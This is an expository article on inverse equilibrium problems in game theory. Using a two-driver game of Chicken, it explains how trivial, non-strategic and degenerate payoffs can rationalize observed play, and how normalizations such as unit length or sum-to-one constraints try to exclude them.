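# Trivial and degenerate payoffs in inverse equilibrium problems

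## Equilibrium play and the task of recovering payoffs from it

An inverse equilibrium problem is the task of finding payoffs that would make the observed joint behaviour of several players an equilibrium. Ordinary game theory does the reverse, deriving players' behaviour from given payoffs. Economists, computer scientists and engineers pose the inverse problem because they can often record what drivers, bidders or firms do but cannot observe the preferences behind those actions. Many payoffs always fit the record, including payoffs of zero for every outcome, so much of the field is concerned with ways to exclude the uninformative ones.

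### Games, joint play and equilibrium

A finite game consists of a list of players and, for each player, a finite set of actions and a payoff function. A joint action is a combination of one action per player. Each player's payoff function assigns every joint action a number that represents how much that player values the result.

Take two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment from different streets. Each can Stop or Go, so there are four joint actions. The payoffs to one driver are these, and the other driver's are the mirror image:

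| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **This driver goes** | 7 | 0 |
| **This driver stops** | 6 | 2 |

This is the textbook game of Chicken, with the payoffs from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. Each player does best by going while the other waits, and worst when both go and crash. These payoffs are the benchmark, the "true" preferences that an observer would like to recover.

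The observer sees only joint play, a probability distribution σ over joint actions. Suppose that a third of the time both drivers stop, a third of the time the first goes while the second stops, and a third of the time the second goes while the first stops. Each driver goes a third of the time, so if they chose independently, they would collide one time in nine. They never both go, so something must be coordinating them. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) describes this as a traffic light that draws a joint action from σ and shows each player only that player's own part.

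In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, possibly at random, and nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, does not require independence. Each player receives a private recommendation, knows the joint distribution σ from which the recommendations are drawn, and cannot gain by disobeying if everyone else obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which σ is a product of distributions, one per player.

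The condition for a correlated equilibrium follows from a short calculation, which Aumann gives for two players. Suppose player *i* receives the recommendation *x*. This is some information about what the others are about to do, so the player works out the probability of each combination of their actions given *x*. The player then compares the expected payoff of *x* with the expected payoff of some other action *y*, using the same probabilities both times, since disobeying changes the payoff and leaves the information as it was. Obedience must do at least as well. Multiplying both sides by the overall probability of the recommendation *x* clears the denominators and leaves the deviation inequality:

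$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(x, a_{-i})\,\big[\,u_i(x, a_{-i}) - u_i(y, a_{-i})\,\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

Here $a_{-i}$ is a combination of actions by everyone except player *i*, and the sum runs over all such combinations. The term $\sigma(x, a_{-i})$ is the probability that player *i* takes *x* while the others take $a_{-i}$, and $u_i$ is player *i*'s payoff function. There is one inequality for each player and each ordered pair of different actions *x* and *y*. If *x* never occurs in the observed play, every term is zero and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, which places no constraint on $u_i$.

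The left-hand side with its sign reversed is the player's regret for not switching from *x* to *y*, which is the expected gain the player forgoes by obeying. Play is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no regret is positive. Regret also measures how far play is from equilibrium, which is useful when the data are imperfect. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, score candidate payoffs by the total amount players could gain by unilaterally deviating from what they did.

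The drivers at the crossing are symmetric, so there are two inequalities to check. A driver told to go knows that the other has been told to stop. Going yields 7 and stopping would yield 6, so the left-hand side is ⅓ × (7 − 6) = ⅓. When a driver is told to stop, the other is equally likely to stop or go. Stopping yields 4 on average, the mean of 6 and 2, while going would yield 3.5, the mean of 7 and 0. The left-hand side is ⅓ × (6 − 7) + ⅓ × (2 − 0), which is again ⅓. Both inequalities hold strictly, so the observed play is a correlated equilibrium of the benchmark game.

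That check used only two differences between payoffs. Let *g* be a driver's gain from choosing Go over Stop when the other driver stops, and *h* the gain from the same choice when the other driver goes. In the benchmark, *g* = 7 − 6 = 1 and *h* = 0 − 2 = −2. The recommendation to go is worth obeying if *g* ≥ 0, and the recommendation to stop if *g* + *h* ≤ 0.

The same game shows why an observer needs to see the drivers' joint play, not just how often each one goes. If both drivers choose independently and go with probability ⅓, the expected gain from going is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2) = 0, so neither can improve and this is also an equilibrium, specifically a Nash equilibrium. Each driver goes as often as in the observed play but receives 4⅔ on average instead of 5. Aumann points out that no mixture of the game's Nash equilibria gives both players 5.

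Aumann argued that the players need not believe in a signal at the crossing. If they start from a common set of probabilities, and it is common knowledge among them that each maximizes expected payoff given private information, their play forms a correlated equilibrium whether or not a mediator exists. The probabilities in σ then describe what people are uncertain about, and each player can choose an action without randomizing. Correlated equilibrium is therefore a fairly cautious assumption for an outsider who knows little about how the players coordinate, but it is still an assumption about motives. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, review laboratory experiments in which a mediator recommends actions. A vast majority of subjects follow the recommendations, but Forges and Ray find it hard to separate the possible rationalizations for doing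 so.

### The inverse problem and its uses

The deviation inequality contains both probabilities and payoffs. The inverse task reverses the usual one by fixing the probabilities and solving for the payoffs. Payoffs rationalize the observed play if they satisfy every deviation inequality, meaning that no player could gain under those payoffs by deviating from that play.

With the probabilities fixed, each inequality is linear in the unknown payoffs. This makes the inverse problem more tractable than computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs, which is intractable in general even with two players. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) show in *Inverse Game Theory* that, for most of the standard families of games with compact descriptions, linear programming can find rationalizing payoffs in polynomial time if the structure of the game is known.

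Payoffs can fit observed play without being the true ones. *Solution concepts* (2026), a set of lecture slides from UPC in Barcelona, gives the two drivers different payoffs from the benchmark: 5 for going alone, 4 if both stop, 1 for stopping while the other goes, and 0 for a crash. Here *g* = 1 and *h* = −1, and the three-way play above is still an equilibrium. But a driver who should stop is now indifferent about doing so, whereas in the benchmark that driver strictly prefers to stop. An observer would record the same frequencies in both games. More generally, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that observation could identify the true parameters only if parameters and equilibria matched one to one, which can fail even when every game under consideration has a single Nash equilibrium.

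People want to recover payoffs for at least three purposes, with rather different requirements. The least demanding is explaining behaviour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that an experimenter should check whether any payoffs are consistent with both the data and a model of behaviour. This test is informative only if the model restricts payoffs in some way.

Predicting play in a changed game requires more. Suppose the city fines drivers 2 units of payoff for going. The fine lowers both *g* and *h* by 2, so under the benchmark payoffs they become −1 and −4, and stopping is better whatever the other driver does. The city could work out how large a fine it needed from the size of *g*, but not from old records of who stopped and who went. Goktas and colleagues apply the idea to Spanish electricity markets, where their method forecast prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical technique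 for time series. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) uses learned utilities for a related purpose, to steer agents toward a desired equilibrium.

The payoffs also matter for judging welfare. Under the benchmark payoffs, each driver averages 5 from the observed play. A traffic light that always sends exactly one driver through, each with equal chance, would give each an average of 4.5, the mean of 7 and 2. An engineer who trusted the benchmark would therefore leave the crossing as it is, but that conclusion depends on the payoffs of 6 and 2 for a driver who stops, not only on the gains *g* and *h*. Much of mechanism design, the branch of economics that chooses the rules of auctions and markets in light of participants' preferences, also depends on more than such gains.

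Economists were fitting preferences to choices long before anyone called the problem "inverse". In the study of revealed preference, they asked whether a buyer's purchases at various prices are consistent with maximizing some utility function. Computational work began with a single agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked which reward functions would make the observed behaviour of an agent acting step by step in a changing environment optimal. They characterized the whole set of such functions and treated its size as a central difficulty. Russell had already noted this difficulty in 1998, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, and it persists even when the optimal behaviour is known perfectly.

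Waugh and colleagues extended the question to several players. A single agent can be said to act optimally or not, but when there are several, each one's best action depends on what the others do. Waugh and colleagues therefore replaced optimality with regret, which they used mainly to predict behaviour.

All of this treats σ as known exactly, which is a stronger idealization than it looks because a tiny change in σ can greatly change which payoffs fit. Suppose that one driver always stops and the other always goes. The second driver's inequality then requires only *g* ≥ 0. If the second driver instead stops once in a million crossings, stopping is part of the observed play and must be at least as good as going. This requires *g* ≤ 0 in addition to *g* ≥ 0, so *g* must be 0. An ordinary sample can't distinguish the two cases, even though the first allows any non-negative *g*. Barbara, Poiani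 and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, use a construction of this kind to prove that the number of observations needed to estimate the set of fitting payoffs grows without limit as the rare action becomes rarer. The crossing example avoids this problem by assuming probabilities of exactly ⅓.

### Payoffs as weights times features

A payoff function that lists a separate number for every joint action soon becomes unwieldy: ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Most work therefore describes each outcome by a few measured properties, its features, and assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of them:

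$$u_i(a) = w_1\,\theta_{i,1}(a) + w_2\,\theta_{i,2}(a) + \dots + w_K\,\theta_{i,K}(a)$$

Here $\theta_{i,k}(a)$ is the value of feature *k* for player *i* when the joint action is *a*. The observer knows the features and has to infer the weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$. Since payoffs are linear in the weights, the deviation inequalities are too, so the problem keeps its form but has fewer unknowns. Features also let the observer use weights inferred from one game in another. For example, an observer who has inferred how much drivers dislike delay and danger at one crossing can measure delay and danger at a second crossing and reuse the weights, assuming the drivers' tastes have stayed the same.

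In *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026) simulate two vehicles approaching an intersection without signals, each choosing to wait or go. The payoff features represent urgency, time pressure, the risk of a near-collision and a baseline preference, all computed from speeds and distances. They also test their estimators on a simpler game of Chicken whose true weights they set between 0.3 and 0.7. With 2,000 observations, the best of three methods missed the weights by 0.084 on average.

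For the crossing, two features are enough. The first is "I move", equal to 1 if the driver goes and 0 otherwise, with weight $w_1$. The second is "collision", equal to 1 if both drivers go and 0 otherwise, with weight $w_2$. A driver who stops gets 0 in either case. A driver who goes gets $w_1$ if the other stops and $w_1 + w_2$ if the other goes. It follows that

$$g = w_1, \qquad h = w_1 + w_2,$$

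and the two conditions for the observed play become $w_1 \ge 0$ and $2w_1 + w_2 \le 0$. The benchmark values *g* = 1 and *h* = −2 correspond to $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -3$: moving is worth 1, and a collision costs 3.

These weights reproduce the benchmark's gains but not its payoff table. A driver who goes alone now gets 1 instead of 7, and a driver who stops gets 0 instead of 6 or 2. Whatever this driver does, the payoff is lower than the benchmark's by 6 when the other driver stops and by 2 when the other driver goes. This difference cancels from every deviation inequality, so it cannot be recovered from the observed play.

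## Why zero and constant payoffs explain any observed play

The deviation inequalities compare a player's payoffs only with one another. If all the payoffs are equal, every comparison is a tie, which satisfies the inequality. Payoffs that give a player no reason to prefer any action therefore fit any observed play. The algebra of the inequalities shows which payoffs these are and how many others fit almost as easily.

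### The rationalizing set is a cone

Fix the observed play σ and consider one player *i*. For two actions *x* and *y*, let $D_{xy}(u)$ stand for the left-hand side of the deviation inequality when the player's payoff function is *u*. It is a sum of payoff differences weighted by probabilities, so each unknown payoff appears with a known coefficient, either a probability or the negative of one. At the crossing, for example, the condition for obeying the recommendation to stop is

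$$\tfrac13 u(\text{Stop},\text{Stop}) - \tfrac13 u(\text{Go},\text{Stop}) + \tfrac13 u(\text{Stop},\text{Go}) - \tfrac13 u(\text{Go},\text{Go}) \ge 0,$$

with the driver's own action written first. No payoff multiplies another, and no constant stands alone. For any payoff functions *u* and *v* and any numbers λ and μ, it follows that

$$D_{xy}(\lambda u + \mu v) = \lambda D_{xy}(u) + \mu D_{xy}(v).$$

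The payoff function *u* rationalizes the player's behaviour if $D_{xy}(u) \ge 0$ for every pair of actions. If *u* satisfies these inequalities, so does 5*u*, because five times a non-negative number is non-negative. If *u* and *v* both satisfy them, so does their sum. For example, the benchmark has gains (*g*, *h*) = (1, −2), and the alternative payoffs from the UPC slides have (1, −1). Adding the two tables gives (2, −3), which also satisfies *g* ≥ 0 and *g* + *h* ≤ 0. Setting λ and μ to zero gives a payoff of zero for every outcome, so $D_{xy}$ is zero whatever σ is.

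A set that contains zero and is closed under addition and under multiplication by non-negative numbers is a convex cone. The points that satisfy each inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the rationalizing set contains the points that satisfy all of them. Zero is in the set because the inequalities are linear and have zero on the right-hand side. Methods that require strict incentives replace that right-hand zero with a positive number, which excludes zero from the set.

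The cone is convenient for computation. Goktas and colleagues point out that the payoffs for which a given play is a Nash equilibrium can form a convex set even when the Nash equilibria of a given game do not. But a method that accepts any point of the cone may return the least informative one. If a method scores candidate payoffs by how much the players could gain from deviating, zero payoffs get a perfect score.

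### Payoffs that make every joint play an equilibrium

A payoff is trivial if every possible joint play is an equilibrium under it. Waugh and colleagues give the zero payoff as the standard example, and Goktas and colleagues extend this to any constant payoff. The full class is larger, because a player's payoff is trivial exactly when that player's own action never changes it.

If $u(x, a_{-i}) = u(y, a_{-i})$ for all *x*, *y* and $a_{-i}$, then every payoff difference in $D_{xy}(u)$ is zero, so the inequality holds for every σ.

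For the converse, suppose that the player's own action sometimes affects the payoff. Then for some combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions, some action *y* gives a higher payoff than some action *x*. Let σ put all its probability on the joint action $(x, a_{-i})$. The sum then has one term, $u(x, a_{-i}) - u(y, a_{-i})$, which is negative. The player would gain by switching to *y*, so σ is not an equilibrium and the payoff is not trivial. At the crossing, suppose the other driver always stops. If *g* is positive, a driver who always stops would gain by going, and if *g* is negative, a driver who always goes would gain by stopping. So *g* must be zero, and the same argument with the other driver always going shows that *h* must be zero.

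The counterexample uses play without randomness, so correlation has no role. The class of trivial payoffs is therefore the same whether the observer assumes correlated equilibrium or Nash equilibrium.

A player's payoff can depend on what everyone else does even if the player's own action never changes it. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call such payoffs nonstrategic. They prove that every finite game splits uniquely into a nonstrategic part, a potential part, in which a single function tracks every player's gains from switching actions, and a harmonic part, which captures conflicts like rock-paper-scissors. Only the potential and harmonic parts affect the equilibria, but the nonstrategic part affects how good those equilibria are for the players.

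Each combination of the other players' actions has a function that equals 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. Every non-strategic payoff is a unique weighted sum of these functions, so the number of functions is the dimension of the space of non-strategic payoffs. A driver at the crossing has two, one for "the other driver stops" and one for "the other driver goes". The gap between the benchmark table and the table built from features is 6 times the first plus 2 times the second. A constant payoff gives both functions the same weight, so the constant payoffs form a one-dimensional subspace of this two-dimensional space.

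A payoff is called trivial when it has no effect on the player's choice. A driver may care far more about whether the other driver stops than about anything under their own control, but observed play would not reveal that preference.

Even an observer who knew every Nash equilibrium of a game could not fully determine its payoffs. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, studies rules that replace each payoff with a new number that depends only on the old number, the player and the outcome. He proves that such a rule leaves the Nash equilibria of every game unchanged only if it multiplies each player's payoffs by a positive constant and adds a non-strategic payoff. In his example, player 1's best responses stay the same if all her payoffs are multiplied by 5, or if she receives an extra 10 dollars whenever player 2 uses his third strategy.

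An observer can never rule out rescaling or non-strategic additions, and one observed play usually leaves much more ambiguity. Both changes preserve the ratio of *h* to *g*, which is −2 in the benchmark, but the three-way play at the crossing is consistent with any ratio of −1 or below.

Assumptions about how the players' payoffs relate to each other can rule out some trivial payoffs, but not all of them. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table has to satisfy both players' inequalities. Barbara and colleagues found that this requirement complicates their proofs. It also prevents a trivial table from varying with either player's action, which leaves only constant tables, including zero.

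### Counting what the inequalities leave open

A driver's payoff table at the crossing has four entries. Two of the four dimensions are non-strategic, which leaves the two gains *g* and *h*. These must satisfy *g* ≥ 0 and *g* + *h* ≤ 0.

With *g* on the horizontal axis and *h* on the vertical, the condition *g* ≥ 0 keeps the right half of the plane, and the condition *g* + *h* ≤ 0 keeps everything on or below the line *g* + *h* = 0. Together they leave a wedge covering an eighth of the plane, with its tip at the origin and its edges along that line and the downward half of the vertical axis. The benchmark (1, −2) lies inside the wedge, and the UPC payoffs (1, −1) lie on its upper edge. Multiplying a payoff table by a positive number moves its point along a ray from the origin.

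The tip of the wedge, *g* = *h* = 0, represents the trivial payoffs. It looks like a single point only because the drawing omits the non-strategic dimensions. Every point of the wedge, including the tip, represents a plane of payoff tables.

Observed play rules out seven eighths of the possible directions for (*g*, *h*) here. Larger games are less favourable. In an experiment by Waugh and colleagues, seven simulated drivers each choose one of four routes home. There are 4⁷ = 16,384 joint actions, so each driver's payoff table has that many entries. The other six drivers can combine their routes in 4⁶ = 4,096 ways, so 4,096 dimensions of that table are non-strategic. In general, the non-strategic share is one divided by the number of the player's own actions, which is a half at the crossing and a quarter in the driving game.

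That leaves 12,288 dimensions that could affect the driver's choices. Only 4 × 3 = 12 inequalities constrain them, one for each ordered pair of different routes. More data would not add inequalities, because these twelve already assume that the observer knows σ exactly. More drivers would make the problem worse, since each one multiplies the size of the table by four without adding inequalities.

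The same kind of count shows that excluding trivial payoffs does little to help an observer test whether the players behave rationally. Let a player have *k* actions and the others *n* combinations of actions. After removing the non-strategic part, there are (*k* − 1)*n* unknowns and *k*(*k* − 1) inequalities. When *n* is at least *k*, there are at least as many unknowns as inequalities. If the inequalities are independent, some payoff makes all their left-hand sides equal to 1. If they are not, some non-trivial payoff makes them all equal to 0. Either way, a non-trivial payoff rationalizes the play, whatever it was. Even if the two drivers crashed every time, any payoff with *h* ≥ 0 would explain the crashes, because it means that each driver would rather crash than give way.

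Waugh and colleagues warn of the opposite outcome, that removing the trivial rewards may leave none. This can happen when the observer restricts the payoffs in advance. Suppose drivers care only about moving, so the model has no collision feature and *g* = *h* = $w_1$. The three-way play then requires $w_1 \ge 0$ and $2w_1 \le 0$, and only $w_1 = 0$ satisfies both. The restricted model fails to explain the data, but a program that accepts any feasible weight would report a perfect fit.

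### Payoffs that fit only through indifference

A payoff is degenerate if it would rule out some kinds of play, and so is not trivial, but fits the observed play only because the player is indifferent among the actions they take. Degenerate payoffs are easiest to see when the players choose independently and use every action some of the time.

In a fully mixed Nash equilibrium, player *i*'s own action carries no information about what the others are doing. Let $U(x)$ be the expected payoff of *x* against the others' observed behaviour, and $p(x) > 0$ the probability that the player chooses *x*. The two inequalities for a pair of actions become

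$$p(x)\,[\,U(x) - U(y)\,] \ge 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(y)\,[\,U(y) - U(x)\,] \ge 0.$$

The inequalities $U(x) \ge U(y)$ and $U(y) \ge U(x)$ can both hold only if $U(x) = U(y)$. Every inequality therefore becomes an equation with zero on the right. If *u* solves these equations, so does −*u*, so the observer can't recover even the sign of the player's preferences.

At the crossing, suppose that both drivers independently go with probability ⅓. The expected gain from going rather than stopping is ⅔*g* + ⅓*h*, which must be zero, so *h* = −2*g*. The wedge has collapsed to a line through the origin, which contains both the benchmark (1, −2) and its reversal (−1, 2). In the reversed table, a driver gets −7 for going alone, −6 if both stop, −2 for stopping while the other goes, and 0 for a crash. A driver with these payoffs prefers a crash to any other outcome and likes going alone least, but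 is still willing to go a third of the time if the other driver does the same.

The three-way play rules out the reversal because a driver's belief about what the other will do depends on which of the two recommendations the driver receives, so both inequalities can hold strictly. Under independent play, the belief is the same after either recommendation, and the two inequalities compare the same expected payoffs in opposite directions, so they cannot both be strict.

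A degenerate payoff can be the true one. If the drivers really are playing the independent equilibrium, their true payoffs are degenerate too, and requiring strict preference would rule out those payoffs along with the reversal.

Such reversals occur throughout a large class of games called harmonic games. Candogan and colleagues prove that choosing every action with equal probability is a Nash equilibrium of every harmonic game. These games form a linear space, so reversing all the payoffs in one produces another with the same uniform equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors is a harmonic game, so an observer who sees two players choose uniformly and independently cannot tell whether paper beats rock or rock beats paper.

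In that example, more than the sign is ambiguous. A player's payoff table has nine entries, and the two conditions that make the three actions equally good on average leave seven dimensions. Three of these are non-strategic, which leaves four dimensions of degenerate payoffs. These payoffs include one that gives both players 1 when their choices match and 0 when they differ. The same record of play is therefore consistent with two opponents trying to outguess each other and with two partners trying and failing to coordinate.

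If the payoff table is large enough, degenerate payoffs exist even when the players' choices are correlated or not random at all. In the seven-driver game, setting all twelve left-hand sides to zero imposes at most twelve equations on 16,384 unknowns. The solutions therefore have at least 16,372 dimensions, of which only 4,096 are trivial. The remaining 12,276 or more include payoffs that, for instance, make a route better in one pattern of traffic and worse in another, by amounts that cancel on average whichever route the driver is assigned. Adding any positive or negative multiple of these payoffs to the true ones would leave every regret unchanged.

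### Rewards that cancel along every path

Trivial payoffs are harder to recognize when an agent acts over several steps, because nonzero rewards at individual steps can cancel out overall. Suppose a driver can get from home to work by a bridge or a tunnel. Each place has a number called its potential, which is 0 for home and work, 10 for the bridge and 3 for the tunnel. Suppose the reward for each leg then changes by the potential of the place the driver leaves minus the potential of the place the driver reaches. The reward for the leg to the bridge falls by 10, and the reward for the leg from the bridge rises by 10. For the tunnel, the changes are −3 and +3. Both routes have the same total reward as before, although an observer might read the new rewards as a strong dislike of approaching bridges.

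This kind of change is known as potential shaping. If $s_t$ is the state at step *t* and $\psi_t$ the potential, the change in reward at that step is $\psi_t(s_t) - \psi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, with a potential of zero after the last step *T*. The sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,\psi_t(s_t) - \psi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\,\big] = \psi_1(s_1)$$

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose. When the next state is random, its expected potential replaces its actual potential, and the terms cancel on average.

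*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that these rewards are the exact counterpart of trivial payoffs. A reward has this form if and only if, under every policy, all actions in any given state are equally good. With a single step, the formula reduces to $\psi_1(s_1)$, a reward that depends on the state but not the action. If the state is what the other players do, this is a non-strategic payoff. The result carries over to games with many steps because, once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces a single-agent problem of this kind.

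They also show when potential shaping is the only ambiguity. For an agent that favours better actions without always taking them, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, ignoring points that the agent reaches with probability zero. The behaviour of an agent that always takes a best action reveals less about its rewards, because multiplying them by any positive number would not change what it does.

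Engineers meet the same difficulty in inverse optimal control, where the observer sees the paths of a moving system and looks for a cost that those paths minimize. Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014), in *Inverse optimal control with polynomial optimization*, note that zero cost always solves the problem and that the solutions form a convex cone. They also construct a nonzero cost that is just as uninformative. A point moves along the interval from −1 to 1, with position *x*, velocity *v* and a speed of at most 1, and has to finish at 0. The cost per unit of time is −2*xv*, which is the rate at which *x*² falls. All paths from the same starting point therefore have the same total cost, the starting value of *x*², because *x*² is zero at the end.

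Every feasible path from the same starting point therefore has the same total cost, so all of them are optimal, even those with pointless detours. From *x* = ½, going straight to 0 costs ¼. Going to 1 first costs ¼ − 1 = −¾, and returning from 1 to 0 costs 1, which also totals ¼.

Rouot and Lasserre (2017), in *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization*, generalize the example. For any smooth function of position that is zero at the destination, the rate at which the function falls along the path is a cost that fits any set of recorded paths. They also describe a second source of non-zero cost functions. If the system's dynamics force some quantity to be zero on every feasible path, the square of that quantity is a cost function that equals zero on all of those paths.

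Excluding only zero is therefore not enough, because it would still admit a constant payoff of 1, every other non-strategic payoff, the reversed preferences of the independent drivers and the cost −2*xv*. Removing every trivial or degenerate payoff would not solve the problem either, because an observer can build a payoff from the recorded data. Pauwels and colleagues do this for a finite set of recorded points, using a cost that is zero at each point and never negative. The equivalent in a game is a payoff of 1 for every joint action that occurs in the data and 0 for the rest. No player can gain by deviating from an outcome that already gives the maximum payoff, so this payoff rationalizes any play. For the three-way play at the crossing, it gives *g* = 0 and *h* = −1, which looks like a sensible dislike of collisions. For two drivers who crashed every time, the same construction would imply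 that they prefer crashing.

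## Fixing the scale and zero point of payoffs

Observed play reveals neither the scale of a player's payoffs nor their non-strategic part, so an observer can fix the scale and zero point by convention, and usually hopes that the same convention will exclude zero payoffs. Payoffs on the same ray of the rationalizing set describe the same preferences in different units. An ideal normalization would select exactly one point from each ray of non-trivial payoffs and exclude all trivial payoffs, but most constraints in use admit trivial payoffs, miss some rays or make the problem hard to solve.

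### Unit length

The most direct way to exclude zero is to require a vector of length one. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, do this for inverse optimization, the version of the problem with a single decision-maker. The observer sees decisions and looks for a cost that those decisions minimize. Their feasibility program asks for a vector of weights θ such that

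$$\langle \theta,\ \phi(\hat s,\hat x) - \phi(\hat s, x)\rangle \le 0 \ \text{ for every alternative } x, \qquad \|\theta\| = 1.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the observed decision in situation $\hat s$, and φ lists the features of a decision. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call the length constraint nonrestrictive because multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the minimizers. Any non-zero vector can be rescaled to length one, so the constraint removes only zero. Every remaining vector is equally good under the program, so they prefer to pick the incenter, which lies deep inside the cone.

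Excluding zero achieves little if the unknowns are raw payoffs. At the crossing, a driver's table with ½ in all four cells has length one, and any other nonzero non-strategic table can be rescaled to length one. If the unknowns are weights, the result depends on the features. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues require features that vary with the decision, but that alone is not enough. If the observer uses one feature for going and another for stopping, both vary with the driver's action, yet equal weights of about 0.71 have length one and give the same payoff for either action. The features "I move" and "collision" avoid this, since only zero weights on them make both *g* and *h* zero.

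Requiring the gains to have unit length makes the feasible set nonconvex. For example, (0, −1) and (0.71, −0.71) both fit the three-way play and have length one, but their midpoint has length 0.92. Requiring a length of at most one would restore convexity but would also allow zero again.

Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, show what the constraint does in the classical case of a linear program. A planner chooses *x* to minimize a cost *c*·*x* subject to linear constraints *Ax* ≥ *b*, and the observer sees the choice $x^0$. The inverse problem is to find *c* and multipliers *y* satisfying

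$$A^{\top}y = c, \qquad c^{\top}x^0 = b^{\top}y, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad \|c\|_1 = 1,$$

where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the costs. For a feasible choice, the first three conditions mean that *c* is a non-negative combination of the constraints that hold with equality at $x^0$. If $x^0$ lies in the interior of the feasible region, there are no such constraints and only *c* = 0 satisfies them. With the norm constraint the problem becomes infeasible, even if $x^0$ is very close to the boundary.

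Chan and colleagues look for the smallest change to the decision $x^0$ that would make it optimal for some cost vector of unit size. Without this normalization, the measured error would always be zero, because every decision is optimal under zero costs. For any feasible $x^0$, the problem has a closed-form solution in which the costs are the rescaled coefficients of the nearest constraint.

A crossing model whose only feature is "I move" shows the same effect. As before, the only exact fit to the three-way play is $w_1 = 0$. If the observer requires $|w_1| = 1$ and minimizes total regret, a driver who likes moving has a regret of ⅔ from the times they stop, and a driver who dislikes moving has a regret of ⅓ from the times they go. The best fit is therefore a driver who dislikes moving. This describes the benchmark poorly, but the observer can tell from the positive regret that the model does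 not fit.

Babier, Chan and colleagues (2018) solve one such problem exactly in *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Model Fitting and Evaluation*, although the norm constraint makes it non-convex. They measure length by the largest absolute entry, so some entry must equal 1 or −1 and the rest lie between those values. Each choice of entry and sign gives a linear program, so *n* unknowns require 2*n* programs. The two gains at the crossing would need four programs, and the full payoff table of one driver in the seven-driver game would need 32,768. Other norms can require exponentially many.

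One linear program is enough if the observer knows that every cost is non-negative, because the sum of absolute values is then just the sum of the costs. *Inverse Learning* (2020) describes a related shortcut, which makes the multipliers *y* sum to one instead of normalizing the costs. This works if the relevant constraints are non-redundant and none is an equality. An equality is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, and equal multipliers on the two would cancel, which would allow zero costs again.

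### Parameters that sum to one

Kuleshov and Schrijvers use a linear constraint from the start. They require each player's parameters to sum to one, a "non-degeneracy" condition that excludes all-zero parameters.

Their games describe payoffs through outcomes. A joint action triggers some set of outcomes, player *i* attaches a value $v_i(o)$ to each outcome *o*, and the payoff is the sum of the values triggered. The program is

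$$\text{minimize } \sum_i f(v_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_{ixy}\cdot v_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i, x, y, \qquad \sum_o v_i(o) = 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

The inequalities are the usual deviation inequalities in compact form. The entry of $c_{ixy}$ for outcome *o* is the probability that player *i* is told *x* and *o* occurs if the player obeys, minus that probability if the player switches to *y*. Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to compute these entries without listing every joint action, which keeps the program small in games with many players. The function *f* selects among the solutions. If *f* is zero, every feasible point is optimal and the program is linear.

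The crossing fits this framework in two ways, and the condition fails in both.

Suppose first that each of the four joint actions is its own outcome, so that the parameters are a driver's four raw payoffs. This is a small graphical game, in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of the neighbours in a network. Exactly one outcome occurs whether the driver obeys or not, so the entries of each $c_{ixy}$ add up to zero. Equal parameters therefore make every inequality hold with equality, and a payoff of ¼ everywhere satisfies all the constraints. Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that constant parameters are a valid solution in graphical games. Requiring the payoffs to sum to one does not restrict incentives here at all. Adding the same number to all four payoffs can bring their sum to one without changing *g* or *h*, so the whole wedge remains feasible, including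 its tip.

Now let the parameters be the weights on "I move" and "collision". The two inequalities are $w_1 \ge 0$ and $2w_1 + w_2 \le 0$, and together they give

$$w_1 + w_2 \le -w_1 \le 0.$$

The sum cannot be 1, so the program has no solution. Yet the benchmark weights, 1 and −3, rationalize the play and make obeying strictly better for each driver. Their sum is −2, and no positive rescaling can make it positive. If the program were used as a test of behaviour, one use that Kuleshov and Schrijvers propose, it would wrongly classify both drivers as irrational.

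The verdict also depends on how the modeller defines the features. If the modeller replaces "collision" with "no collision", which equals 1 unless both drivers go and has weight *z*, then *g* = $w_1$ and *h* = $w_1$ − *z*. The benchmark then has weights of 1 and 3, which rescale to ¼ and ¾. The sum-to-one condition now leaves $w_1$ between 0 and ⅓, and this range contains a representative of every non-trivial payoff that fits. The model can express the same incentives in both versions.

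The problem affects any game whose outcomes are mostly costs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers apply their program to congestion games, where each parameter stands for the delay on a road with a given number of users. If the parameters enter the inequalities as utilities, their true values are all negative and cannot sum to one. Any solution the program finds must then have at least one positive parameter, which implies that drivers benefit from being on some road at some level of traffic. Treating the parameters as costs and reversing the inequalities avoids this, provided the modeller knows in advance that every outcome is a cost.

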